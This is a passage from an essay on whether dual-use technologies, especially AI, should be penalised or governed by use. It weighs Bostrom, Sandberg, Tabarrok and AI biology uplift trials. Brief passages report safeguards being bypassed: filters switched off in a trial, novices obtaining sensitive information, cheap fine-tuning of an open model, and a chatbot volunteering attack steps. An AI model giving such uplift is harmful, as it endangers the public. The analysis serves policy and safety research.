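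People can still disagree about which category a technology belongs in. Sandberg classes seat belts as defensive because the basic car stays the same, but they could equally be called a modification. Substitutes also bring their own dangers. *The low‐carbon risk society* identifies 12 trade-offs between risks for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving renovations. The scheme also has no category for a tool that both increases and reduces the same risk, which is a bigger problem for a rule about equal help. For example, a flaw-finding program is defensive when a maintainer uses it but risk-increasing when a thief does. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are varied and hard to predict.

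For AI systems, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, propose six elements to examine, each with two features. They help with different parts of the judgement:

| Element | Features to examine | What they make easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Range of tasks; skill at each | How much anyone could do with the system, for good or ill |
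| Accessibility and control | Who can use it and at what cost; how complex their interactions with it can be | Whether attackers and defenders will both have it |
| Adaptability | Ease of altering it; ease of transferring its abilities to other systems | Whether users can strip out safeguards or build specialised defences |
| Release and spread | Control over distribution; ease of running it and building it into other products | How quickly each side can adopt it |
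| Safeguards | Filters and refusals; monitoring and audits | How much misuse the developer can block or notice |
| Social and political context | International stability; strength of regulation | How likely people are to attack and how well institutions can respond |

Corsi and colleagues consider AI systems generally neutral between attack and defence, but they expect that attackers will often have an advantage in practice because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They note that the same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another.

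When Corsi and colleagues apply their list of 12 features to disinformation, many of the features help both sides. If users can easily alter a model, propagandists can remove its filters, and defenders can update it to recognise new tactics. Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to future work, so two reviewers could agree about all 12 features and still disagree about which side gains more. Many of the features also depend on how the developer releases the system and how governments regulate it, so a funder reading a proposal would have to predict those decisions as well as the technology.

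### The two ways to be wrong

Suppose tests suggest that a tool makes defenders and attackers each five times as effective, but each figure could be off by two in either direction. The tool might make defenders seven times as effective and attackers only three times, or the reverse. Evaluators would call it equal because they can't tell which side it favours. Penalising every such tool would penalise some that favour defence, while treating them all as neutral would let through some that favour attack.

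Governments have arguably made both mistakes. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s out of concern about criminals and national security, but encryption also protects bank transfers and private messages from criminals. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no significant military value in it. Sandberg recounts that American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

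The censors' mistake became visible when the other side built an aircraft. The mistake of penalising a useful defence is usually harder to see, because nobody can point to the break-ins that an unbuilt tool would have prevented. Evaluators who learn only from visible failures will therefore tend to become too strict.

How strict evaluators should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If letting through a tool that favours attack would cost A, and penalising one that favours defence would cost D, evaluators should penalise a tool when the chance that it favours attack exceeds D/(A + D). This threshold is 10% if A is $90 million and D is $10 million, and 50% if the costs are equal.

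The number of evaluators also affects which tools get funded. If ten funders judge a harmful tool independently and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. A beneficial tool goes unfunded only if all ten wrongly reject it, which almost never happens at the same error rate. Sandberg calls this pattern the unilateralist's curse when the action is harmful, and notes that it is a blessing when the action is good. Having many independent funders therefore helps defences get funded but makes dangerous work harder to hold back. A regulator whose approval everyone needs would let through fewer harmful tools but block more useful ones. Real funders often consult the same experts, so their mistakes are less independent than this calculation assumes.

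### Whether imperfect sorting beats none

A defender of sorting can reply that it only has to be better than treating every tool the same. The table tests this reply with invented numbers. It assumes 100 tools, each favouring either attack or defence, the costs of $90 million and $10 million given above, and evaluators who classify each kind of tool correctly 70% of the time.

| Tools that favour attack | Loss if all are let through | Loss if all are penalised | Loss with sorting |
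|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $180 million | $980 million | $348 million |
| 10 | $900 million | $900 million | $540 million |
| 50 | $4,500 million | $500 million | $1,500 million |

Sorting the tools is clearly worthwhile when ten of them favour attack. When only two do, the evaluators flag about 31 tools as dangerous, and fewer than 5% of those are. Allowing every tool would then cause about half as much loss as sorting. When 50 favour attack, penalising every tool causes the least loss. For sorting to beat the better of the two policies that treat every tool the same, the evaluators would have to be about 85% accurate when two tools favour attack, and more than 90% accurate when 50 do.

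The reply still works if evaluators can ignore weak evidence. They can start from the better uniform policy and depart from it only when the evidence about a particular tool is strong enough to change the decision. Even poor sorting then does no harm on average beyond the resources it uses, provided the evaluators know how unreliable their sorting is. They also need some idea of how many tools favour attack, and nobody has a reliable count.

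A financial penalty for dual-use work might also make sorting less accurate. Applicants would have a reason to describe their work as defensive, and reviewers often rely on them to explain what a new technique can do.

### Judging tools that already exist

Nielsen thinks it is often reasonably clear whether a present technology raises or lowers risk, and gives flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear cases of lowering it. But differential technological development is meant to guide investment in new technologies according to their long-run effects, which he finds very complicated to judge. Hiram Maxim, for example, wrongly claimed that the machine gun, which he invented, would make war impossible.

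Sandberg thinks people can best anticipate a technology's effects in three circumstances. The first is when the danger follows from a defining feature, as when researchers deliberately make a virus more transmissible. The second is when the technology improves in small steps, so that people can extrapolate from earlier versions; he considers it very foreseeable that larger language models would enable new kinds of scams. The third is when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe the effects and respond, as they did with cars. A model that finds software flaws meets the second condition fairly well, because developers can test how its predecessors helped people attack and repair software. It may fail the third, since a new model can reach millions of users within days.

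Waiting for evidence has a drawback, which Sandberg illustrates with the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to influence when it is new, but that is when people know least about its effects. By the time they know more, companies and users depend on it. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that changing the relative timing of technologies can still help even when some harmful technologies are late in their spread, for instance by speeding up a defence. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, concludes more cautiously that anticipating effects and changing the timing are both "sometimes viable".

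Nielsen proposes to keep revising the classification, with independent evaluations from diverse sources. A US study of synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems, took a similar approach. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, in 2016 the Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to assess how people might misuse the field. The resulting framework helps experts assess current capabilities, identify the technical barriers to further ones, and watch for advances that remove those barriers. A funder could write such a barrier into a grant and require the researchers to stop for a new assessment once they overcome it.

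## The case for penalising: rare attackers and irreversible harm

A hospital that loses its files to a thief can restore them from a backup, but nobody can restore the dead after an engineered epidemic. People who want to penalise dual-use capabilities mostly have disasters like the epidemic in mind. They can accept that most tools do more good than harm, and that evaluators often misjudge which side a tool favours, and still argue as follows:

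1. Some tools put mass destruction within reach of small groups, or even of one person.
2. A few of the people who gain this ability would try to use it.
3. Defenders have to stop every attempt, while attackers need only one success.
4. Nobody can repair some of the resulting losses.
5. A tool that makes both sides equally more effective is therefore a net loss, and whoever funds, builds or releases it should bear a cost for doing so.

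AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* collects several arguments of this form, including one that applies to tools that help every user equally. Large projects have always needed many workers, so it was hard to carry out a project that most people would refuse to join, such as a massacre. If AI can do the work, the few people who want a massacre no longer need helpers. A vaccine company can use the same AI, but it could always hire staff. A tool that helps every user equally might therefore give the biggest boost to projects that other people would refuse to help with. AI Impacts adds that this reasoning doesn't show how large the effect would be.

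### Weapons that anyone could make

In 2002, Bostrom called equal advances in offence and defence neutral. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions can't be uninvented. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

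Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students would have guessed the reason and foreign scientists would have found the method themselves. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance.

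The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who are preparing a serious crime.
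- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

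A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same group could instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. A tool that saved the same amount of work in both cases would be far more dangerous in the second.

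He also describes dangers that involve no lone attackers, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or an experiment that goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Keeping tools away from small groups would not help against these.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that destructive power is passing to smaller groups. He has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. The lack of such data is fair evidence against a gradual shift, but not much evidence against a sudden discovery like Szilard's. Hanson also worries that people who reason from very unlikely extremes will make bad policy. A funder who wants to penalise a particular project still needs some reason to think it could lead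 to a black ball, and Bostrom's urn metaphor does not provide one. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, takes the danger seriously but says that nobody yet knows a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity.

### The few who would try

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. Righetti estimates that an advanced AI system would increase the number of people able to engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. If, for illustration, each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to destroy a city, the chance that at least one person is both able and willing would rise from about 9% to about 63%.

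This assumes that people who can engineer a virus are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, but they may be less likely. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, says the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds that lack of expertise less reassuring, because he thinks many malicious people are of average ability and AI could supply what they lack.

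The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can have the motive, the money and some of the skill for mass killing. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated and some with scientific training. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had been predicting. Nielsen reports that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, a tiny fraction of what its leaders wanted. Aum is good evidence that such attackers exist, but also that a well-funded group with trained members can fail. Since few groups have tried, nobody can estimate a success rate from the record.

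Bostrom estimates that halving the number of these people would cut the risk of this kind of devastation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. It might take one or a thousand. If that uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers makes the difference between safety and disaster in only 5% to 10% of cases. The same arithmetic applies to halving the number of people who have the tool, so a mild penalty that discourages half the potential users would do little against a black ball. A penalty would have to cut access by a factor of a hundred or a thousand to matter much, which would make it close to a ban.

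### Stopping every attempt

If attackers make 100 attempts a year and defenders stop 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in a year and about 63% in ten years. If a tool raises attempts to 1,000 a year and helps defenders just enough to keep stopping 99.9%, the chance reaches 63% in a single year. When one success would end everything, the chance of a first success matters more than the average number of successes, which is the better measure for harms people could recover from.

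However, the attacker also has to succeed at every step of an attempt. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera describes a biological attack as a chain of steps, from obtaining materials to releasing the weapon. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of working, the overall chance is less than 1%. She concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the odds extremely low. If AI raised one step to 90%, the overall chance would go from 0.8% to 1.4%. If it raised all seven, the chance would be 48%. Her conclusion holds as long as there are several steps that AI cannot help with. The calculation also assumes only one try at each step, but a patient group could repeat the ones that fail.

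Defenders can put obstacles at several points in the chain. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND, an American research organisation, recommends combining restricted access, screening of orders for materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts independently, one attempt in a thousand would get through. The claim that "defenders have to succeed every time" therefore applies to the defence as a whole, not to each layer.

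Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, police so closely that officers intercept anyone preparing mass destruction, or establish effective global governance. He considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour forgoing some research, such as work on enriching uranium with less energy or a smaller plant, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. But he thinks delay cannot solve a lasting vulnerability. He sees preventive policing as the only general solution to lone attackers, and he sketches a system in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. He barely discusses the drawbacks of policing every user, which are also a serious problem for anyone who would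 rather leave tools available and govern their use.

Nielsen thinks the best reply available to sceptics is that people have usually allowed innovation and dealt with its problems as they arose. For every failure, such as leaded petrol, he counts thousands of successes. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but later it would depend on capabilities growing slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Experts can fail to foresee a sudden jump. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

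### Losses that nobody can repair

A disaster that ended civilisation would destroy the benefit of everything people would have done afterwards, which can far exceed the value of any one tool. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a society that gains 100 units of benefit a year until a disaster ends it for good. If the yearly chance of that disaster is r, the society lasts 1/r years on average, so its expected total benefit is the yearly benefit divided by r.

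| Effect of the tool | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of ruin | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Doubles both | 200 | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| Benefit up 5%, chance of ruin doubled | 105 | 0.2% | 52,500 |
| Benefit up 5%, chance of ruin up 1% | 105 | 0.101% | about 104,000 |

When harm is recoverable, a tool that doubles both benefits and harms leaves people better off if the benefits were larger to begin with, but when harm is irreversible, doubling both leaves the total unchanged. Few tools could double all the benefits a society enjoys, while a single tool might double the chance of ruin, so supporters of a penalty see the third row as the realistic one. The fourth row shows that their conclusion does not follow from irreversibility alone, because a tool that adds very little to the chance of ruin can still be worth having. The table also gives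 a benefit a thousand years away the same weight as one next year, which many people would reject.

Most modelled disasters are much smaller than extinction. Righetti's imagined epidemic kills 2.5 million people. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population is about 1.2 billion, nearly 500 times as many, and even a loss on that scale might not be permanent. Each death is irreversible for the person and their family, which is reason enough for strong precautions. But anyone who defends a penalty by citing the risk of extinction should explain how the tool in question could lead to it.

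### When one mistaken holder is enough

A dangerous capability can also spread without bad intentions, through the same unilateralist's curse that affects independent funders. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want to serve the common good and can each release something without the others' consent.

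Suppose 20 laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging its release as safe. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one releases it. In general, with N holders and a chance p of error, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With only five holders, it would be 23%. To reduce it to 5% with 20 holders, each could err no more than about once in 400 decisions.

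In their fuller model, Bostrom and his co-authors assume that each holder's estimate of the value of releasing the result equals the true value plus a random error. True values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Even if the group's average estimate is accurate, the most optimistic member decides whether the result is released. To correct for this, each holder should release it only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two holders, or 1 when there are four. A penalty on release could have a similar effect, because holders would wait for a larger expected benefit.

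The paper recommends a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone until the group is no more likely to act than it should be. They can do this by sharing their reasoning, by allowing for the chance that they are the most optimistic, or by deferring to an institution or a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference could set guidelines. In the late 1970s, by contrast, the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known this, and each had chosen to keep it secret.

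If all 20 laboratories relied on one safety assessment, the chance that anyone released the result would be closer to 5%, although they might then all release it. The curse also applies to vetoes. If any of 20 reviewers can veto a beneficial tool and each independently makes a wrong objection 5% of the time, they will block it 64% of the time. A penalty system with many vetoes would therefore replace a bias towards releasing harmful tools with a bias towards blocking beneficial ones.

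Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the further objection that history contains many mavericks who turned out to be right, although their contemporaries would have voted against them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its reply on this concession. That reply is good where society can undo a mistake. The record of past unilateral acts is less reassuring about irreversible ones, since nobody would be left to record an act that ended civilisation.

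### Keeping the tools from rogue actors

One way to reduce the number of holders is to treat advanced AI somewhat as governments treat the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to keep AI that could help make weapons away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They pair this with deterrence between the great powers and with competition in industry and defence. Their nonproliferation proposal has three parts:

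- **Compute security** means knowing where the most advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling. Governments would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and chips could report their own location.
- **Information security** means protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- **AI security** means that companies build in measures to detect and prevent malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens.

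This proposal goes beyond a graded penalty to suppression. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rival states can agree on it because none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons. It would still let well-controlled companies and laboratories use the models, so many defenders would keep their tools.

The three parts vary in how well they suit biology. The comparison with uranium works best for very large models, which take enormous numbers of chips to train. Hindustan Times points out that a relatively small model, trained further on good biological data, can already design new viruses that infect bacteria. Tracking chips would do little to control such a model. Protection from theft and built-in safeguards achieve little once a developer has published the weights. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model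 much more helpful to someone seeking a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, has replied to proposals of this kind that they can delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it.

### Biology as the test

Biological weapons fit the argument better than any other current example. One person might release a disease that spreads on its own, and Amodei says biological weapons worry him most because they are so destructive and so hard to defend against. Researchers have also measured how much AI helps beginners, which helps test the claim that such tools let more people carry out attacks.

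*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, one simpler than influenza, from its known genetic sequence.

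Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI got further on average. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, and 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. In an analysis designed after the trial, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

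The trial was too small to settle the matter. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The models date from mid-2025, GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and more capable models have since been released. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

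A trial of computer work had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the developers' safeguards.

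### Knowledge or practical skill

The contrast between the two trials suggests that knowing what to do is only part of making a virus. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Hindustan Times also points out that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch someone perform the techniques. If practical skill is the main obstacle, penalising AI models that give biological advice would burden researchers without hindering attackers much.

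Other findings from the same trial point the other way. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to require the kind of skill people learn from a mentor. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would quickly produce plausible but mistaken answers. An analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only barrier. This matters for any forecast because developers are steadily making models more accurate but cannot give beginners manual skill.

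Attackers may also need fewer manual skills in future. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. That was a legitimate project, and a terrorist would first need access to similarly expensive equipment. People who already have some training, as some members of Aum Shinrikyo did, are a more immediate concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that they may gain more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

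### What developers have found

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, wrote that the few existing studies gave no clear evidence that AI made it easier to obtain pathogens than the internet did. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is much weaker than showing that the models do help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of such help, lists a 2.53-fold uplift for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Hong and his co-authors cite the second International AI Safety Report (2026) among works that treat the step from good test scores to laboratory success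 as understudied.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the AI companies acknowledge the risk and are strengthening safeguards, but say the chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Some of the experts they hired as testers are more alarmed. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that, when discussing a hypothetical attack, one chatbot volunteered further steps he had not thought to ask about.

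Developers also have to decide what to compare a new model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 does. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection calls it not statistically significant. Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to measure what one more release changes. But if five developers in turn each release a model that helps 1.2 times as much as the last, each release looks minor, yet the total help grows to about 2.5 times what it was. A penalty based only on the latest step would miss most of that increase.

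### The same tools speed vaccines

None of these trials measured what defenders gain, so they cannot show whether AI helps both sides equally in biology. AI clearly gives defenders some help. The Stanford researcher Brian Hie used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He told the New York Times that newer versions can produce proteins that might help fight cancer, and might also create new toxins. Some scientists warn that tighter limits on AI in biology could slow drug discovery. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

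Much of the time needed to deliver a vaccine comes after design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that design takes 30 days and testing, manufacture and delivery take 270. A tool that makes design ten times as fast shortens the total from 300 days to 273. An attacker who spends 30 days on design and 270 in the laboratory would also save only 27 days with such a tool. But the attacker can do this work before anyone knows about it, whereas people are already dying while defenders work on a vaccine. The same time saving is therefore worth more to a defender who has prepared, for example by testing vaccines against a whole family of viruses before an outbreak.

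A penalty on everything that teaches biology would slow this preparation. Bostrom suggests a narrower measure, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order and people cannot buy their own machines for making it. A vaccine researcher could still order what the work requires, with some paperwork and delay. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, as Homeland Security Newswire notes. Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker with or without excellent AI advice, but only while making DNA without a supplier remains difficult.

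## The case for neutrality: leave the tool available and govern its use

People who favour governing use would leave a dual-use tool available, secure the things an attacker would need or target, and punish people who do harm. For example, a company that screens DNA orders guards against a biological attack without restricting the AI models that might advise the attacker. The case for this approach rests on the claim that rules work better when they apply to what people do with a tool than to the tool itself. Supporters often also argue that technology is neutral. Some mean that tools carry no values of their own, while others mean that a tool which helps everyone equally leaves everyone as safe as before. Both claims are doubtful, but the case for governing use doesn't depend on either.

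### Whether tools carry values

In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, the philosopher David Morrow precisely defines the idea that tools carry no values in order to argue against it. As John Danaher explains in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an invention is neutral on this definition if it can do net harm only when its users have vicious preferences or when decent users act in ignorance, and net good only when its users have decent preferences or when vicious users act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if it deserves moral condemnation. On this view, if a thief uses a flaw-finding program to rob a bank, the blame belongs to the thief.

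Morrow replies that inventions change behaviour by making some actions easier, which can lead decent people to do harm together. Fishing crews with rods can hardly empty a large fishery, but crews with industrial equipment can destroy the stock they all depend on, even though each wants only to make a living. Something similar could happen in software security. If 500 well-meaning people each use AI to send a volunteer maintainer one report of a possible flaw, the maintainer may never reach the report that matters.

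Danaher finds the argument plausible but has doubts about where it draws the line. A fisherman who understands the problem and keeps overfishing seems to deserve some blame. Danaher also thinks Morrow's definition makes neutrality too easy to establish, because it counts a technology as neutral whenever users didn't know what it would do, even if nobody could have expected them to know. If inventions can push people towards harm, they can also push them towards good, as when cheaper monitoring makes fishing quotas easier to enforce.

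Even when a technology meets Morrow's definition of neutrality, that establishes only who deserves the blame. A device that could only kill would count as neutral, since only people with vicious preferences would knowingly use it, but a government would still have good reason to ban it.

Luciano Floridi, another philosopher, objects to calling technology "neutral". In *On Good and Evil* (2023), he compares two motionless balls, one with no forces acting on it and the other with equal forces pushing it in opposite directions. He thinks technology is never like the first ball, because designers always build it for some uses rather than others. He calls technology "double-charged". A child's butter knife and a bayonet can both spread butter and wound, but their makers shaped them for different jobs. Floridi considers digital technology strongly tilted towards good when people design it properly,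 and he holds designers responsible for the tilt.

A developer could design a flaw-finding program to favour defence by having it write a repair for every flaw it reports or check that the user owns the code. These measures would work only as long as users couldn't undo them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can try. Floridi, who argues against the view that governments should legislate only about use, shows that designers share responsibility for the outcome. But that doesn't mean a rule about design will prevent more harm than a rule about use.

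Miller writes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology now widely reject the claim that tools carry no values, though he notes that it is still unclear whether talk of values in technology states facts or is a figure of speech. Someone who favors governing a tool's use can accept that tools carry values without weakening their case much.

### Whether technology shifts the balance

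If attack and defence have kept pace through centuries of invention, people have less reason to fear the next tool that helps both. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that they have, and offers three kinds of evidence:

- **Computing.** The cost of computing power has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberattack, and viruses and ransomware do not threaten a large share of the online economy. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online.
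- **War.** The share of the world's people who died in war each year between 1400 and 2013 varied a great deal but shows almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.
- **Biology.** The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable change in the number or severity of biological attacks.

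Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes attackers more vulnerable. He offers this explanation tentatively, but concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

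War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Ben Stewart points out that castles favoured defenders until cannon could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War until tanks helped attackers. These shifts need not show up in death counts. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, adds that a worldwide death rate can't measure a balance that differs from one pair of opponents to another. An advantage for defence can even raise the death rate by making wars last longer, as it may have in the First World War. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* suggest that deaths depend more on how many people a country will sacrifice before it gives up than on the balance.

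The lack of a trend is also less comforting than it sounds. One commenter reads the chart as swinging between about 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. For a world of eight billion people, that is the difference between 80,000 deaths a year and eight million. A swing like that could be a disaster even if the rate later returned to normal. Cullen makes a related point about conquest. A society that an enemy destroys during a brief period of offensive advantage gains nothing when the advantage disappears. (He also argued that the worst wars were becoming deadlier, but later wrote that another commenter's statistical analysis had moved him significantly away from this view.)

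A different problem with the evidence from computing is that people choose what to put online. Several LessWrong commenters note that encryption has shifted strongly in favour of defenders. Before modern ciphers, a skilled codebreaker had a fair chance of reading other people's secrets, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. Without that shift, banks and shops would have kept much more of their business offline, so attacks might still have threatened only a small part of a smaller online economy.

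The falling price of genome sequencing is also weak evidence about attacks. Reading a genome is different from building a virus, and a price drop matters only once it makes something affordable to a buyer. If a terrorist group has $10,000 and a method costs $10 million, the group still can't afford it at $1 million, but could after two more tenfold cuts.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to Tabarrok's pattern. The writer gwern notes in another comment that nuclear weapons far more destructive than any yet used are technically feasible, though the record of past wars could not show this. Perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been able to build such a weapon, so it is not reassuring that billions of people have lived without anyone using one. The cost and difficulty of making the material have kept that number of governments low. *Governability by Design* explains that only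 about 0.7% of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs, and weapons-grade material usually requires more than 90%. Defence never caught up with the bomb, and a tool that made the material cheap would remove the obstacle that has kept it from small groups, which is the possibility behind Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

Scholars disagree even about whether nuclear weapons favour attack or defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) classes them as favouring defence, presumably because few countries would dare invade a state that has them. That classification makes sense for a war over territory, but not for an attacker who only wants to destroy a city.

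Tabarrok's explanation fails in the same case. The commenter Wei Dai notes that a person who wants to end the world with an engineered disease is not also a defender, so making attack easier doesn't put that person in more danger. Tabarrok's pattern is therefore most relevant to states and professional criminals, who have something to lose.

### How defenders adjust

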